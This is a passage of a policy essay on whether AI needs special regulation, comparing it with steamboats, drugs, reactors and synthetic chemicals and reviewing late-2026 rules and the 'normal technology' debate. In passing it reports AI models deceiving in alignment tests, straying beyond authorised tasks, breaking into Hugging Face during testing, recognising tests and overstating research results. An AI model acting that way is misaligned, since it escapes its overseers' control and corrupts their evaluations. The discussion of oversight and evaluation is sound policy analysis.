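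Insurers need data on past losses to set prices, and they need most of their customers not to claim at once. Boilers rarely exploded at the same time, but thousands of companies may use the same AI model. If an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a claim each year, and the claims are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If all the businesses use the same model and a single flaw would make them all claim, the average is still 100 a year, but the insurer would get no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 in the other.

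Nuclear insurers had trouble covering very large losses too. When American companies began building power reactors, private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for each. In 1957 Congress promised up to $500 million more from the government and capped the industry's liability at the total. Hatz notes that scholars have studied such arrangements as a precedent for AI catastrophes. Liability caps with government backing make sure that victims get some money, but a company whose losses are capped has less reason to prevent the worst accidents. Insurance will probably work better for ordinary business losses than for catastrophes.

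### The rules in late 2026

No American regulator approves AI models before release, but companies sometimes withhold their own models. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The newspaper reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

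This decision is good evidence that a developer can hold a model to a standard before release without stopping for years. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But the company chose the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. Under different management or with a more threatening competitor, it could have chosen to release the model anyway, a choice that a drug company doesn't have.

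The day after that report, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), a voluntary agreement with President Trump. They settled the first deadlines on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance. The controls are meant partly to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their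 work.

The accord also doesn't define who may audit or what makes an auditor independent, as Desai complains in *Schellman CEO* (2026). A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or leave the main risks out of the audit. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements. But the steamboat law of 1838, under which owners paid their own inspectors, had much the same weakness, and Congress took 14 years to correct it. The White House is already considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

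State AI laws are binding but don't require developers to get approval. A year after Newsom's veto, California passed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation. Like the 1906 drug law, the California law requires accurate information but not proof of safety. New York has passed a similar law. The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Congress had not enacted the plan when AGORA recorded it in July.

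The EU goes further, because the Commission can now enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and restrict a model's sale. But developers can release a model without the Commission's approval and contest any objections afterward. Once the postponed rules for high-risk uses apply, providers will have to show that they comply before sale, though most will assess themselves.

| Tool | What it requires | Does AI meet the requirement? |
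|---|---|---|
| Approval of a whole model | A fixed product, a defined use, a measurable outcome and power to block sales | Partly: a law could fix the version and supply the power, but uses are open-ended and many harms have no agreed measure |
| Approval of one application | The same, for a single use | Mostly, if the provider must report changes to the underlying model |
| Safety case and licence | Agreement on how the system can fail | For some specific harms |
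| Resident inspectors | Access, and experts who don't depend on the company | It could, since few companies build the most advanced models |
| International inspection | A scarce input that inspectors can count | Partly: chips for new models, nothing for published ones |
| Regular testing, as with boilers | Results that hold in real use | Partly, because models can recognise some tests |
| Insurance | Records of past losses, and claims that seldom come all at once | For ordinary business losses, but not for catastrophes |
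| Publication of safety plans and incident reports | Known developers and a clear definition of an incident | Yes, for large developers |

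## Whether AI is a special case for regulators

Most tools that worked for boilers, drugs and reactors partly fit AI, so anyone who wants a new kind of regulation has to show why the remaining gaps are unusually hard to close. Pace, generality or opacity alone is not enough to show that. Computer chips improved very quickly for decades, computers could run any program, and people took aspirin for most of a century before anyone explained how it worked. But each of these technologies lacked at least one of the three properties, and regulators could make use of that. Aspirin stayed the same molecule while doctors collected evidence about it, and fast chips ran programs that programmers could read. AI may be harder to regulate because it has all three properties.

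### How the properties compound

Suppose a regulator wants to know that a model gives seriously harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests in every kind of situation where people use it. By the rule of three, each situation takes 3,000 tests without a failure. If nobody can reason from one situation to another, then

tests per year = 3,000 × situations × versions per year

A product with one use and one version needs 3,000 tests, while a model with 10,000 kinds of use and four versions a year needs 120 million a year. If researchers understood why the model behaved well in 100 of those uses, they might be able to skip testing the other 9,900. Each property therefore makes the others matter more. Opacity would matter much less in a product with a single use, and generality would matter much less if engineers could calculate what the product would do.

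A large developer could afford 120 million automated tests. Listing the 10,000 situations would be harder, because users keep inventing new ones. Even a complete list would be less useful because models can recognise some tests.

Fast change also leaves less time to learn from experience. Aspirin had been sold for more than 80 years before officials linked it to Reye's syndrome, whereas AI developers now replace models within months. Heavy use partly compensates for this. Ruling out a drug injury that affects 1 patient in 10,000 takes 30,000 patients, and a chatbot with a billion requests a day gets 30,000 requests in under three seconds. Immediate, visible failures should therefore come to light even if a model lasts only three months. This may not be true of delayed harms, such as a flaw in AI-written software that attackers discover two years later.

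Pace sometimes helps, too. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can correct a fault for every user within days, which no boiler maker could do.

### Synthetic chemicals

The closest earlier match to AI is probably the synthetic chemical industry. The European Commission estimated in 2001 that world production of chemicals had grown from 1 million tonnes in 1930 to 400 million, about 9% a year. Many substances had several uses. Manufacturers put polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), oily liquids that barely burn, into transformers, paint, hydraulic fluid and carbonless copying paper. Chemists knew the exact structure of these molecules but often had little idea what they would do in a body or in the environment. American companies began making PCBs commercially in 1929, and the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen found them throughout his country's wildlife in 1966 while looking for pesticide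 residues.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) show that even good tests can miss a danger. In 1930 the American chemist Thomas Midgley inhaled some and blew out a candle to demonstrate that they were neither poisonous nor flammable. He was right, and companies used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, a danger nobody had thought to test for.

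The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 banned PCBs by name but let companies keep selling the roughly 62,000 substances already on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could show that one posed an unreasonable risk. The agency generally needed some evidence of danger or widespread exposure before it could order tests, but tests were often the only way to get evidence of danger. In 1984 a National Research Council committee estimated that 78% of the chemicals made in the largest amounts lacked even minimal toxicity data. By 2005, according to congressional auditors, the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 substances and restricted five.

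The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos under the federal chemicals law and issued the ban in 1989. A federal court overturned most of it in 1991, partly because the EPA had not shown that its remedy was the least burdensome one. Congress removed that requirement in 2016 and told the agency to keep at least 20 high-priority chemicals under review at a time, with about three years for each. At that minimum pace, reviewing the roughly 42,000 listed substances that companies still made or imported would take over 6,000 years, although many are surely harmless.

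European lawmakers put the burden on companies instead. Under a regulation in force since 2007, a company must supply safety data on any substance, old or new, that it sells in quantities of a tonne or more a year. By the last deadline, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances. Many of the files lacked data that the law required, but officials at least knew what was missing and which companies had to provide it. The American failure was therefore due in large part to the rules on who had to prove what, as well as to the nature of chemicals.

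| | Synthetic chemicals | Early computing | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Output grew about 9% a year, but each substance stayed the same | Transistor prices fell about 40% a year | New versions every few months |
| Generality | Several uses for one substance | Any program someone could write | Many tasks that someone can describe |
| Opacity | Structure known, effects often unknown | Programs readable, though large ones hard to follow | Parameters known, mechanisms mostly unknown |

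Chemicals differ from AI mainly in that they change more slowly and are less general. What Jensen learned about PCBs in 1966 is still true, and all their uses relied on the same few physical properties. Toxicologists can also estimate a new molecule's effects from those of similar molecules. This method works less well for AI models, because a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked.

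Chemicals were harder to regulate than AI in other respects. Their harms could take decades to appear, and nobody could remove PCBs from the sea. Exempting products already on sale also did more damage with chemicals, because companies may sell the same substance for 50 years. The EU's AI Act gave general-purpose models released before August 2025 two extra years to comply. Developers will have retired many of those models by then, so the exemption should matter less, except for models that people have downloaded and can keep using.

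Early computing came close to AI in pace and matched it in generality, but someone had to write each program. Its worst surprise was malicious software that copied itself between machines, and for a time attackers had a large advantage. According to *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by improving their operating systems, repairing flaws faster and paying people who reported them, and governments didn't restrict access to computers.

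Chemicals therefore have a similar combination of properties to AI, though AI has at least two of them to a greater degree. This precedent is not reassuring, because American regulators were still struggling with chemicals after 40 years.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay on extraordinary intervention, do not think AI needs a special regime. They set out their view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it.

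Their main argument is that inventing AI methods, building products and getting people and organisations to use them well are separate steps. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. Large gains came nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, once owners had rearranged their factories around production lines. They expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

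They also think there are many ways to control AI between approving every decision it makes and trusting it completely. An organisation can give an AI system access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, audit it, and stop it automatically when a reading passes a limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the sender is advertising or stealing passwords. They would put the main defences where attacks are carried out, for example in email filters and in the screening of orders for dangerous biological materials. They call this approach resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm from shocks. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, such as licences to build powerful models or bans on publishing them, because one leak can defeat it and it leaves everyone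 dependent on a few companies' models.

Critics have objected to both the reasoning and the policy. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) points out that a technology could spread gradually and still be unlike anything before it. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly answered this in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025. They wrote that they meant only that we should treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, and that they were not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They also said that "normal" did not mean predictable, since the popularity of AI companions had surprised most observers.

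The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's economics but not their view of safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) discusses whether AI is a normal technology. According to their reply, he thinks it is not, because its dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers, and he thinks this justifies extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that an intervention is extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

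In June 2026, the executive branch used export controls to shut off Fable and Mythos because it feared misuse. The controls burdened Anthropic and disrupted its customers, all of whom lost access.

The essay's premise that adoption would be slow has held up well, with about a quarter of US businesses using AI. Unreliability may be one reason adoption is slow. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan reported that AI agents' accuracy had risen dramatically in about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy may always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can safely give it those. But if it fails unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, it is almost useless without supervision.

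The premise that AI's risks arise when people deploy it has held up less well. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could argue that an ordinary security measure, better isolation of the test environment, would have prevented this. But they wrote in their 2025 newsletter that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard", and the leading companies have found it difficult.

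On misuse, they agree that slow adoption offers little protection, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company. Their case depends on defenders being able to keep up. They estimate that openly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restrictions can delay attackers by only that long. They would use the time to protect hospitals, schools and power grids. They also admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work this requires, which weakens the claim that resilience is a practical alternative.

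### A technology that does its own research

A different argument for treating AI as a special case is that it may one day plan, build and test its own successors without people, which no boiler, medicine or reactor has done. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, so people would not need to invent anything else. Earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves, but people still had the ideas. Steam engines, for example, pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers use old computer chips to design new ones.

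Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI already automates a major part of AI research. He cites METR's estimates of the length of task that AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This length rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, doubling every four and a half to five months. A 50% success rate is still far below what most employers would accept.

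Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so bias in those models could affect it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

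Even so, the effect on overall speed seems modest so far. Anthropic's August risk report described its research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, helps to explain why. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and the rest takes as long as before, then

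overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

When s is 100, research goes 1.35 times as fast with p at 0.26, about 9 times as fast with p at 0.9, and about 50 times as fast with p at 0.99. The share of work that Claude leads is not quite p, because Claude also speeds up work that people lead. But the formula shows how a long period of modest gains could end abruptly if AI took over the last few tasks that need people.

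Those tasks seem to include having good ideas. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

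In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The agents did the engineering, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. Kapoor and Narayanan, who took part, write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the agents dropped promising ideas after testing them on poor data. When an automated review criticised their work, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. Each agent used less than half its budget. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for doubting AI self-improvement, and they recruited collaborators who disagree with them.

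AI does much better when it is improving something it can measure. *An Apple-Picking Model for AI R&D* describes an AI method that made one widely used calculation run over 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who set the task thought its strategy resembled that of the best human entries but was better executed. By contrast, a person devised Muon, a training technique that cut the time in a public model-training contest by 21%.

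Narayanan also argues that self-improvement would not by itself lead to superintelligence or transform the economy, because a new medicine, for example, would still need years of clinical trials. The argument is sound for medicine but less reassuring about cyberattacks, which need no trials. In the same lecture, he said that language models were nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, with a few exceptions in narrow areas such as Erdős's mathematical problems. That judgment is harder to defend after AI's mathematical results since then, although a computer can check a proof and nobody has a comparable check for a research plan.

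Makrehchi, who proposed the forecastability test, also suggests that AI would break with the past if it materially improved its own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. Work that Claude leads under supervision does not meet that condition. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon also lists Google's thresholds for automating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch puts the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at about 30%.

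The chance that AI will advance very quickly is too high for a government to ignore. In one scenario published by Anthropic, computing power is the only limit on how fast AI improves itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company would like the world to be able to slow or pause development. *Radical Optionality* recommends building governments' capacity now, because AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years and nobody knows what form it would take. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to many restrictions, but they also want governments to be ready to change course. Both sides could support regular reports on how much research AI leads and whether people still approve the results.

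### Does a new technology need its own law?

Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on cyberspace law that the subject made no more sense than "the law of the horse". Courts have decided many cases about people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them, but he argued that a student learns more from the general law of contracts and injuries. He also thought lawmakers understood the internet too poorly to write good special rules for it.

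The law professor Lawrence Lessig replied in 1999 that cyberspace could teach lawyers something general. A shop assistant can usually see that a customer is a child, so a law against selling pornography to children works reasonably well in a shop. On the internet of the 1990s, website operators could not see who was visiting, so the same law would fail unless the government also changed the software, for example by requiring some proof of age. Lessig concluded that software regulates people alongside law, social norms and prices. AI fits this account well. For example, a rule that no legislature wrote, applied through Anthropic's classifiers, limits what users of Fable may ask about viruses.

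Ryan Calo extended the argument to robots in 2015. He stressed that robots combine data with physical force, that they act in ways their makers did not plan, and that people respond to them almost as if they were alive. Jack Balkin of Yale replied that a technology has no essential qualities that settle what the law should be. He argued that the legal problems come from the new uses people keep finding for it and from who has power over whom. His warning is useful for AI because much of what looks like a property of the technology, such as the secrecy around training data, is a choice by companies.

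Dickinson sides with Easterbrook and would leave most new technology to general law. From the printing press to ChatGPT, Dickinson writes, people have greeted new technology with wonder, then fear, then legislation. Dickinson argues that officials can't gather the detailed knowledge that good rules need, and that large companies can shape the rules to keep out competitors.

Several of Dickinson's examples, such as novels and comic books, are panics over things that did little harm, so steamboats are a better test. Lawsuits under the 1838 law did little to make them safer, but the detailed, steamboat-specific rules of 1852 made a large difference. General law works well for an identifiable wrong with a solvent defendant, but much less well for a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible.

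The legal scholars and the AI researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by "distinct".

| Position | A new property? | Far more of a familiar one? | A new combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Not so far, though self-improvement could bring a break later | In ability, yes; in speed of adoption, probably not | Not a reason for special treatment |
| Those who expect full self-improvement | Yes, once people are no longer needed | Already, in the pace of research | Secondary to self-improvement |
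| Easterbrook and Dickinson | No | Perhaps, but general law can adapt | General law can adapt to this too |
| Lessig | Not necessary for the argument | Yes, in how far software governs conduct | Not necessary |
| Calo, on robots | No | Partly | Yes |
| Balkin, on robots | Doubts that properties settle the matter | Depends on use | Depends on use |

Only the second position requires AI to have an unprecedented property, and AI has not yet shown one. The case for special rules today has to rest on the degree to which AI has familiar properties and on how it combines them. Those are weaker grounds for an entirely separate body of law, but they can justify specific duties for the few companies that build the most capable models, much as Congress wrote special rules for passenger steamers and left other ships to ordinary law. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Narayanan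 and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against AI's present harms, such as deepfakes. Lawmakers can pass those laws without first deciding whether AI is a normal technology.
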